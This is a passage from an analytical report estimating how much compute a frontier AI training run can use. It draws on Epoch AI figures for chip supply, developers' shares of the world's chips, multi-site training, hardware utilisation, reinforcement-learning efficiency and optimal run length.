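The number of chips will grow more slowly if packages keep getting larger. Dean projected that Rubin would have 1.2 times as much silicon as the B200. If the average package grows by that factor each year, the number of chips will grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year. A reasonable range for 2026 and 2027 is therefore a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 a year, and the memory shortage makes the lower half more likely.

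Data on logic wafers show why this pace can't simply continue. Epoch AI estimates that world output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew by a factor of 1.5, from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. The share used for AI grew by a factor of 1.4, from 7.1% to about 10%. Together, these changes more than doubled the number of wafers used for AI.

AI's share of advanced wafers cannot keep rising indefinitely. The number of EUV machines should grow only about 1.2 times a year until 2030. If the supply of advanced wafers grew at that rate from 2025 and AI's use of them grew 1.9 times a year, AI would need 25% of the supply in 2027, 63% in 2029 and essentially all of it in 2030. After that, AI's use could grow no faster than the supply. Taking wafers from other products will probably also become harder well before then. Cheap phones and other products whose makers can't pay much lose their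 wafers first, and TSMC already reports that rising component prices are hurting those markets. The remaining customers, such as Apple, can pay far more. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, another set of notes on the interview, says Patel expects Nvidia alone to hold over 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. Little of the remaining growth on that process, the most important one for Rubin, could then come from taking other customers' wafers.

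Growth of about 1.1 to 1.5 times a year is more plausible for 2028 to 2030. At the low end, packaging capacity grows 1.3 times a year, as it would if TSMC went from 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 to 260,000 a year later, and packages keep getting 20% larger each year. At the high end, packages stay the same size, the supply of advanced wafers grows 1.2 times a year, and AI's share of it roughly doubles in three years. Both ends assume that buyers have enough money and electricity to use every chip. If either runs short, the number of chips made each year could stop growing or fall.

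## What part of the world's chips can go into one run?

One training run can use only a small part of the world's AI chips. Many of the chips belong to companies that don't train frontier models. The companies that do train them also need chips for customers and experiments, and their chips are spread across many sites. In the formula for the training bound, the developer share and the run share account for these limits.

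### Owners and users

Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, and that Meta owned about 2.3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, while OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

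A company's frontier AI developers may get only part of the chips it owns. Google's finance chief said that in 2025 around half of the company's computing for machine learning went to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, a direct competitor. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. It owned more computing power than OpenAI rented, but its frontier AI division probably had less than OpenAI did.

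Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers had for research, training and serving customers, whoever owned the chips. The last column of the table shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks were operating worldwide.

| Developer | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
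|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the operating stock. The three that don't belong to a large cloud or advertising company (OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI) had about 3.5 million, or 22%. If the operating stock is 12 million H100e, the lower estimate, OpenAI's share rises to about 15% and the three companies' combined share to 30%.

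Epoch AI doesn't break down the remaining computing power, but suggests that much of it goes to smaller developers of language models and to companies running models that anyone can download. Other users generate images and video, or work on biology, robotics and recommendation systems.

### How reliable the estimates are

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It used 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from the power, Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after allowing for installation time. This gives about 900 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025.

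Epoch AI checked its power-based estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the prices of the time would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year, within 6% of the power-based estimate. The main remaining doubt is whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW covers only computing equipment or also cooling and other building systems. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it includes those systems, which would reduce the estimate to just over 1 million H100e.

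The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, since Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, also supports a large total, since it alone had about 470,000 H100e.

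Google DeepMind's supply depends mainly on how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100e in operation, half of it in the cloud business. It assumes that DeepMind's models used about 35% of the cloud half, mostly to serve business customers, and that DeepMind used about 57% of the other half. DeepMind's overall share is then 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, or about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI says that both percentages involve significant guesswork. Its estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess, that the frontier AI division had about half of the 1.7 million H100e Meta was operating.

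SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, whose size the company has described in detail. Epoch AI's documentation gives an estimate of 635,000 H100e, rather than the 615,000 in its announcement, because it allows for the possibility that Colossus 2's second phase may have started early.

The estimates also depend on which chips count as a developer's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that could increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25%. Epoch AI leaves these chips out, which is right for bounding the size of a training run, because OpenAI probably cannot take them from Microsoft's customers to train on.

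### How the shares are changing

The leading developers have been adding chips faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI's estimates for the same five developers add up to about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, so their computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI's share of all the capacity ever sold rose from 5.6% to 8.5%. That is a factor of 1.5 in a year, the rate Dean assumed for the leading company in his forecast.

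The trend seems to have continued in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing this year, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025.

Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI's new chips are as efficient as a GB200, it would then have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. If sales grow as projected earlier, about 42 million H100e will be operating worldwide by then, so OpenAI's share would be 13% to 16%.

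A developer's share can also change suddenly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX. The contract gave Anthropic almost half as much computing power as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

Developers' computing power cannot grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips indefinitely. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their computing power every year, while the stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only slightly faster than the stock. A forecaster can reasonably assume that developers' share will rise for the next two or three years, but not for the next ten.

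### What developers do with their chips

Developers use their chips to serve customers and to do research and development (R&D), which includes training. The split varies between companies and from year to year.

| Developer and year | R&D | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $2 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
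| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | 50% |

The amounts show spending on computing and come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI inferred Anthropic's spending on computing to serve customers from its revenue and profit margin. Only one company appears twice, but its R&D share fell by a third in a year as its products became more popular.

Training a finished model takes up only a small part of R&D compute. Developers also run experiments, use models to generate training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' R&D compute spending with the cost of the final training runs for their released models.

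OpenAI spent 9.6% of its R&D computing budget on final training runs in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The other two companies are Chinese and much smaller. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D computing over a year and used 12.3% of it for final runs, while MiniMax spent $141 million and used 22.6%.

Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' R&D spending from their Hong Kong IPO prospectuses. They estimated how many FLOP each released model took to train, how efficiently the chips ran, and what an hour of chip time cost. For OpenAI, Epoch AI counted models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and left out trial runs done in preparation for final ones.

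MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, but the cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D falls to about 12%, although this is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes work on those models. Three companies are a small sample, and only OpenAI was at the frontier. Still, final runs would have to cost several times the estimates to make up most of R&D.

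Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Spending is still the better measure for the run share, because the run share is the fraction of chips that a run occupies, and the formula includes utilisation as a separate factor.

### From a share of the year to a share of the chips

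A training run usually takes up a larger share of a company's chips than of its yearly computing spending, because the run doesn't last all year. OpenAI's final training runs cost about 7.4% of its computing spending in 2024. If all of that had gone to a single 100-day run, the run would have occupied 7.4% × 365 ÷ 100 = 27% of OpenAI's average capacity.

The $500 million covered several models. If it had paid for three equal 100-day runs, each would have occupied about 9%. OpenAI's largest run probably occupied a share between these two figures, unless it was much shorter than 100 days.

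The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025, for a model called Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 250,000 H100e for frontier AI at the end of 2024, so the run used around 13% of that total. Because the total is uncertain, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The run also used less than a third of the 100,000 H100s in a cluster that Meta had built to train such models.

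A young company with few customers can put a larger share of its chips into one run. xAI trained Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of that year xAI had only 20,000 to 60,000 H100e outside Colossus 1, which opened in September. If the run came before Colossus 1 opened, it may have used a third or more of the company's chips.

A developer with more chips doesn't always make its largest run bigger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its R&D spending on computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that extra training after pretraining was a better use of its chips at the time, and it probably didn't want to delay the release to scale up that extra training further.

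### Why older estimates were higher

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that one training run could use 26% of the world's AI chips, with a range of 16% to 40%. It multiplied the share of the world's chips that one developer could have, 33%, by the share of those chips that the developer could use for one run, 80%.

The 80% comes from assuming that serving a model takes as much computing power as training it did, and that each year's training takes four times as much as the last. A developer serves last year's model while training this year's. If last year's training took 1 unit of computing power, serving that model now takes 1 unit and training the new one takes 4. Training therefore gets 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80% of the total.

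More generally, if training grows by a factor of *g* each year and serving a model takes *r* times as much computing power as training it, then

*training share = g ÷ (g + r)*

With *r* = 1, the share falls to 67% if training only doubles each year, and to 50% if it stops growing. By this argument, then, the share is high only while training grows quickly.

OpenAI's figures contradict the assumption that serving customers would take the same amount of computing as R&D had taken a year earlier. At the end of 2024 OpenAI had about 384,000 H100e. If it used 74% of them for R&D, R&D had about 280,000. A year later R&D had half of 1.74 million, or about 870,000. That is about threefold growth, not far from the assumed factor of four. But serving customers took the other half, which was also about three times what R&D had used a year earlier. With *g* and *r* both about 3, the formula gives 50%.

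The argument also treats all R&D as training. Even when OpenAI spent 74% of its computing budget on R&D, close to the predicted 80%, nine tenths of that went to experiments and other work. 80% is therefore far too high an estimate of the share of computing that developers normally use for training.

However, Epoch AI was asking what a developer could do, and a better argument applies to that question. A developer can train on new chips when they arrive and use them to serve customers later. If its computing power quadruples every year, it doubles every six months, so half of its capacity is always less than six months old. The developer could give all of those newer chips to one run, which would then use 50% of its computing power, without taking any older chips away from customers. In the meantime, its service would have to stop growing, and its experiments would also have to run on the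 older chips.

The 33% developer share was also too high. It was Google's estimated share of the world's chips at the beginning of 2024, when Epoch AI thought Google had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e out of 1.5 to 3.5 million. Epoch AI excluded Google's Nvidia chips but assumed that Google could use all of its TPUs for its own models. By the newer estimates, DeepMind had 10% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, less than half of Google's share. If a developer has 10% of the world's chips instead of 33%, and uses 80% of them in one run, the run uses only 8% of the world's chips.

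### The largest single site

Chips training the same model must constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are in the same place. The size of the largest AI data centre limits any run that uses only one site.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100e in September 2024. New Carlisle had 470,000 in December 2025, and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio reached 760,000 in May 2026. By mid-2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million.

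The world's stock has grown quickly too, so even these sites hold only a small part of it. New Carlisle had about 3% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. Colossus 2 had about 4% of the roughly 26 million H100e operating in mid-2026.

The trend may slow. The largest site in Epoch AI's projections is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. If the record grows from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in those 18 months, it will have doubled about every ten months. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would pass 6 million by then. Developers may still announce larger sites, but they would have little time to build them.

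Keeping a run at one site also limits the share of chips it can use. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 39% of Anthropic's computing power, and Colossus 2 had about 45% of SpaceXAI's. The largest site that OpenAI used was Microsoft's in Atlanta, which had 370,000 H100e, equal to 21% of OpenAI's total, but Microsoft uses that site too. A developer will almost certainly need several sites to put more than about half of its chips into one run.

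### Training across several sites

During training, the chips update the model after each batch of data. A developer can give each site a complete copy of the model and part of every batch, so the sites need to exchange only their proposed changes, once per batch. Google did something like this when it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, though it didn't say how far apart they were.

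Distance itself is a minor problem. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre connecting the main American data-centre regions. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go around it, and an update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would allow a run of around 6e31 FLOP, more than a million times as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

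The amount of data is a bigger problem. In the standard method, each site sends data equal to roughly twice the model's size for every update. For a model with 16 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, that is 256 trillion bits. A single high-end network switch, which handles 51.2 trillion bits per second, would take 5 seconds to send that much.

Epoch AI assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The 16-trillion-parameter model would need 320 trillion tokens, or about 5.3 million batches. At 5 seconds per batch, the updates alone would take about 300 days. The run would total 6 × 16 trillion × 320 trillion, or about 3e28 FLOP, which is the most that one switch could support in that time.

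Developers can install many switches and fibres in parallel. Epoch AI expected connections of 4,000 to 20,000 trillion bits per second between data centres by 2030. At the lower speed, sending each update would take 0.06 seconds instead of 5. Epoch AI concluded that such connections would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, and that finding enough electricity would be harder than connecting the sites.

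These limits assume that chips keep working while the data travels. If they have to wait, less of the run's time is left for computing. By the same rule, a run of 5e27 FLOP would train a model of about 6.5 trillion parameters on 2.2 million batches. Exchanging updates would take about 53 days in total with one switch, but only about nine days with eight switches, which is a small part of a 100-day run.

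Connections between sites are therefore unlikely to prevent an all-out effort if the developer has installed them in advance, but a developer that decides in a hurry to combine distant sites may find the links too slow. The chips may also differ from site to site. Anthropic rents Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and Amazon's Trainium2 made up a little under half of its computing power at the end of 2025. Splitting one run across different types of chips would be harder than using identical ones, so Anthropic's practical limit may be closer to half of its fleet than to all of it.

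### Usual practice and an all-out effort

An all-out effort could also raise the developer share. At the end of 2025, Google could have given DeepMind about 2.3 million H100e, or 14% of the operating stock, without taking any chips that outside cloud customers were using. But it would have had to shut down the AI behind its other products, including advertising.

Other developers would have to rent more chips, which is expensive at short notice. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour, whereas customers typically paid $3.30 in August 2025 to rent a GB200 on a three-year contract. If the chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, renting another 1% of the world's operating stock at the same price would cost about $1.1 billion a month. The richest developers can afford a few extra percentage points if enough owners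 are willing to rent.

The ranges below are for the best-supplied developer in late 2026.

| | Developer share | Run share | Share of the world's operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 10–16% | 10–30% | 1–5% |
| All-out effort | 12–20% | 50–80% | 6–16% |

The estimate for usual practice uses a developer share of 10% to 16%. The low end is DeepMind's estimated share at the end of 2025, and the high end is the share OpenAI could reach by the end of 2026. The run share is based on OpenAI's 2024 spending and Meta's Behemoth run. The largest site has about 4% of the world's stock, so a run at a single site can reach most of the resulting range for one run.

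In an all-out effort, the leading developer would start with at least 12% of the world's stock and might rent enough to reach 20%. It could put 50% of its chips into one run by stopping nearly all its experiments, or by training on everything installed in the past six months. To reach 80%, a company that divides its chips as OpenAI did in 2025 would also have to divert more than half of the computing power that serves its customers. Few companies would give up that much revenue for several months, so 80% is realistic only for a developer that has few customers or expects an enormous return from the run. A government that forced several developers to pool their chips could use more than 16% of the stock (80% of a 20% share) in one run, since the five largest developers together had 38% of the operating stock at the end of 2025.

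## How do utilisation and run length turn chips into training compute?

Large pretraining runs usually reach 20% to 40% of their chips' peak speed, and reinforcement learning probably reaches less. Doubling the length of a run doubles the number of operations, just as doubling its speed would.

### What utilisation measures

Engineers call a run's utilisation model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, and calculate it from the speed of training:

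*utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s of one chip)*

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as data passes forward through the model, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work. Attention, which compares each token with the others in the text, adds to this total. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each generated token.

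*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that model FLOP utilisation (MFU) reflects the progress of training rather than everything the chips execute. Developers often save memory by having chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and this repeated work doesn't raise MFU.

The result is only as accurate as the count of operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GB200 chips whose utilisation was 26% by formula but 34% by the chips' hardware counters. The two normally differ by one or two percentage points. According to the paper, such formulas can become wrong without anyone noticing when developers change a model's design, so published figures for unusual models may be off by several points.

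### What keeps chips below their peak

Chips sometimes have to stop calculating while they exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the overhead of one common kind of exchange at 10% to 15% on only 64 chips. Assigning machines to a job at random can also make it two to three times slower on a cluster of 512 chips, because its traffic has to cross congested parts of the network. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which network faults and traffic from other tasks slowed training by 35% on average.

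Another loss comes from idle stages. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide the layers into stages on different chips and pass data through them like an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first data arrive, and the first stage runs out of new data before the last one finishes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, gives the size of this loss:

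*idle time ÷ working time = (stages − 1) ÷ (V × M)*

Here *M* is the number of pieces in each batch of data, and *V* is the number of separate groups of layers on each chip. With four stages, 16 pieces and one group of layers per chip, the idle time is 3 ÷ 16, or 19%, of the working time. Splitting each chip's layers into two smaller groups would halve the idle time, but data would have to move between chips more often.

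The formula also helps explain why utilisation falls as runs get larger. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, it kept the batch the same size, so each group of chips had fewer pieces of the batch to work on. Speed per chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second, so doubling the number of chips made training only 1.86 times as fast.

Chips also wait for data from their own memory. During these waits, MFU drops, but the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software shows can stay high. Meta also found that midday heat slowed the chips, making speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day.

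Failures stop training altogether. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of the unexpected ones had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes.

Larger runs will need systems that keep most chips working when a few fail. At the failure rate per chip of Meta's Llama run, a run on 500,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every six minutes. If each one stopped the whole run for 17 minutes, the run would make no progress. The six minutes is a rough guide, because failure rates vary widely. *TrainMover* reports an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 of Meta's GPUs, and 2.7 hours for the Llama run, which used 16 times as many. At the smaller jobs' rate per chip, the Llama run would have failed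 about every half hour.

The share of time spent on effective training varies widely at other companies. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites a ByteDance system that used 9,600 GPUs and spent 97% of three months on effective training. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilisation but lasted about 57, which means its chips were making progress only 44% of the time.

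### Why shorter numbers lower the ratio

Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's peak speed, but training speeds up by less. *LLMQ* (2025), which tested 8-bit training on single machines, found a gain of about 50% for large enough models. Shorter numbers speed up matrix multiplication but not the other steps. If two thirds of the original time went on work that now runs twice as fast, the whole run would be 1.5 times as fast.

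Suppose a training run has a utilisation of 40% at 16 bits. Switching to a lower precision doubles the chips' peak speed but makes the run only 1.5 times as fast, so utilisation falls to 30%. The developer is still better off because training is faster.

Some authors avoid this fall by still dividing by the peak speed of the older format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trains at 4 bits but divides by the 16-bit peak. On a chip with a 4-bit peak four times as high, a reported utilisation of 60% would be 15% of the 4-bit peak. Either convention works in the formula for the training bound if the peak speed and the utilisation refer to the same format. Multiplying an 8-bit peak by a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak would overstate the run's compute.

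### Llama 3.1 405B, worked through

Meta's paper reports that the model had a training budget of 3.8e25 FLOP and trained on up to 16,384 H100s in a 16-bit format. At 989 trillion operations per second each, the chips had a combined peak of 1.62e19 FLOP/s. They could have performed 1.01e26 operations at that rate in the 72 days that Epoch AI gives for the run. Utilisation was therefore about 38%, slightly below the 40% calculated earlier from rounded figures.

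Meta reported utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in a later stage with much longer texts. These figures cover only the time the run was working, whereas the calculation above averages over all 72 days. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 16,384 chips would need 67 days to perform 3.8e25 FLOP. That is 93% of the 72 days, which is consistent with Meta's statement that useful training took up more than 90% of the time.

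The agreement is less certain than it looks, because Meta's model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the model. That is 78 days on 16,384 chips, which would put utilisation at only 35%. The difference may come from whether attention is counted. NVIDIA's benchmark for the same model counts 9% more operations per token than the 6 FLOP per parameter rule. If Meta's 41% also includes attention, the run used about 4.1e25 FLOP, and its utilisation over 78 days was 38%. The chip-hours may also include work outside the main run. For a forecast, a range of 35% to 40% covers these possibilities.

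### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Developers of the largest closed models rarely publish their utilisation. The best recent disclosure is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer of open models. It gives utilisation of 21% for pretraining while the run was working, or 18% including restarts, and 13.7% for midtraining, a later stage that taught the model to handle very long texts.

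| Run | Utilisation while working | Including interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 175 billion parameters, 12,288 GPUs | 55% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 H100s | 41% | 35–40% |
| Image and video model, 256 GB200s | 26% | – |
| Beam, pretraining | 21% | 18% |

The ByteDance figure comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, and the range for Llama is the one calculated above.

Beam's design probably explains much of the gap. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, so its chips have to store and exchange a lot of data for relatively little arithmetic. The number format could also matter. If the 21% refers to an 8-bit peak, the same speed would be 42% of the 16-bit peak.

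Epoch AI found that utilisation had risen by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), but only 22 models had the necessary data. Extending that trend would be unwise, because sparse models like Beam, shorter number formats and the growing role of reinforcement learning all lower utilisation.

### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time writing attempts at each task. *SortedRL* (2026) finds that this phase, which is limited more by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic, can take 70% of the computing resources when attempts run to 16,000 tokens.

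Most other measurements put generation at between half and nine tenths of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. *BatchGen* (2026) gives 60% to 80%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) measured lower shares of 49% and 58% on a smaller system. The share depends heavily on the length of the attempts, so it is likely to rise as developers train models on longer tasks.

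Some attempts are also much longer than others. In the simplest method, the model can't learn from a batch until the last attempt is complete, so chips that finish early sit idle. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that chips spent half their total time waiting for the slowest worker. Adding chips helps little, because each attempt is still generated one token at a time. Doubling the number of chips used for generation made the whole process only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

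*TIDE* (2026) estimates that chips sitting idle or running inefficiently wasted 17% to 40% of the chip-hours in each step. Developers can recover some of this time by letting chips start new attempts while other chips are still generating text or training, as Beam's developers did. This removes the waiting, but the chips that generate text are still limited by their memory.

None of these studies gives a utilisation for a whole run, but the operation counts allow a rough estimate. Suppose the training phase reaches 40% and the model trains once on every token it generates. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter and generation takes 2, so generation adds a third to the useful work. If *r* is the share of time that goes to generation, then

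*average utilisation = 40% × (1 − r) × 4/3*

The result is 27% when generation takes half the time, 13% when it takes three quarters, and 5% when it takes nine tenths. Reinforcement learning therefore uses far more chip time than you would estimate from its FLOP total.

Beam used more chip capacity for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. It was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3e24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. At 18% utilisation, that required a peak capacity of 1.9e25 operations at 16 bits. Reinforcement learning used 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, with a peak capacity of about 6.4e25 operations at 16 bits if all of them ran throughout. That is more than three times the capacity used for pretraining, or almost seven times if the 18% refers to an 8-bit peak.

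### Serving chips and whole fleets

People also use "utilisation" to mean the share of time that chips are busy. Nick Corvino's figures for China, 55% for chips serving users and 80% for training chips, measure this share, not MFU. A chip generating text for a few users can be constantly busy and still run at only a few per cent of its peak arithmetic rate.

Fleet-wide utilisation, such as Corvino's 20%, also covers chips that are waiting for a job or aren't yet online. Using it in the training bound would discount idle chips twice, since the operating stock already leaves out chips that aren't installed and the run share leaves out those doing other work. The right input is the MFU of the run alone, averaged over its full length, including interruptions.

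### How long runs last

All the estimates of how quickly runs are getting longer come from Epoch AI's data, but they cover different models and periods.

| Growth per year | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | Notable models of all kinds | Since 2010 |
| 1.4× (1.3 to 1.5) | 38 language models, each among the five largest when published | Since 2020 |
| 1.5× (1.4 to 1.7) | Frontier models | Since 2018 |

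Run length grows faster at the frontier because many notable models are small and take little time to train. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a study of 95 runs up to about 2023, found no relationship on average between a run's year and its length, but the longest run of each year tended to get longer.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, and outsiders speculate that GPT-4 took about 100. The longest of the 95 runs, in 2019, lasted six months. Developers with fewer chips sometimes accept longer runs. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, gives training times of 36 days for the 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for the 7-billion-parameter model, and an estimate of about 215 days for the 40-billion-parameter model.

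If frontier runs took about 90 days in mid-2024 and got 40% longer each year, they would take about eight months by mid-2027. Longer runs have accounted for a substantial part of the growth in training compute, so future growth depends partly on whether runs can keep getting longer.

### Why runs don't lengthen without limit

A long run has to start early, when chips and training methods are worse. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer has to finish by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods once the run has begun. Let chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* a year. A run of *L* years uses technology that is *L* years old when it finishes, and so is worse than the latest by a factor of *e^(−gL)*. The run's effective size, which gives credit for better methods as well as more operations,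 is

*effective size ∝ L × e^(−gL)*

Starting earlier raises the first factor and lowers the second. The slope of the curve is *(1 − gL) × e^(−gL)*, which is zero when *L = 1/g*. Until the run reaches that length, an extra day of training gains more than is lost by using older technology, and beyond it the loss is larger.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs, estimating that each year a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. The continuous rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, 0.30 and 1.10, so *g* is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the developer has to buy all its chips at the start and its budget also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, *g* rises to 2.31 and the best length falls to 5.2 months.

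The next table compares the lengths in the original paper with those from the newer rates.

| What improves over time | 2022 rates | Newer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months | 9.9 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months | 5.2 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6.8 months |

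The headline limit of 14 to 15 months comes from the second row. The paper's 2022 rate of algorithmic progress, about 1.7 times a year, came from image-recognition models, and the paper said it was probably too low.

A training run can be shorter or longer than the optimum and still keep most of the effective size. At the newer rates for chips and algorithms, a 100-day run has 71% of the effective size of the optimal 8.6-month run, and a one-year run has 94%. A developer can therefore release its model more than five months sooner and lose less than a third of the effective size.

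The 8.6-month limit is a judgement about what developers would find worthwhile, not a cap on how many FLOP a run can contain. Better algorithms don't add operations, so a developer who wanted only the largest possible total, and could add chips along the way, would train for 3.3 years at the newer rates.

### Do developers behave this way?

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model's assumptions and found that they describe past behaviour poorly. The average run used a type of chip that was 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the computing it got per dollar. New chips appear every year or two, so waiting a month or two usually doesn't get a developer better hardware. Members of EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, said that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict for such planning. Still, the longest run in the data exceeded only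 the strictest limit tested, 5.4 months.

The model also assumes that the developer buys its chips for one run, although it can use them for something else afterwards. If the developer could rent any number of chips, it would do best to wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on a huge number of them. A frontier developer can't do that, because its largest run would need a substantial part of the world's stock, and no run can spread its work over unlimited chips.

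In the discussion of that study, an Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh a model's improvement during training against the drawbacks of releasing it later. But he expected a limit of about a year on training runs to hold while chips and algorithms keep improving quickly. This is plausible even if nobody calculates the optimal length, because a rival that starts later with better methods can release a better model at the same time.

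### Adding chips and continuing old models

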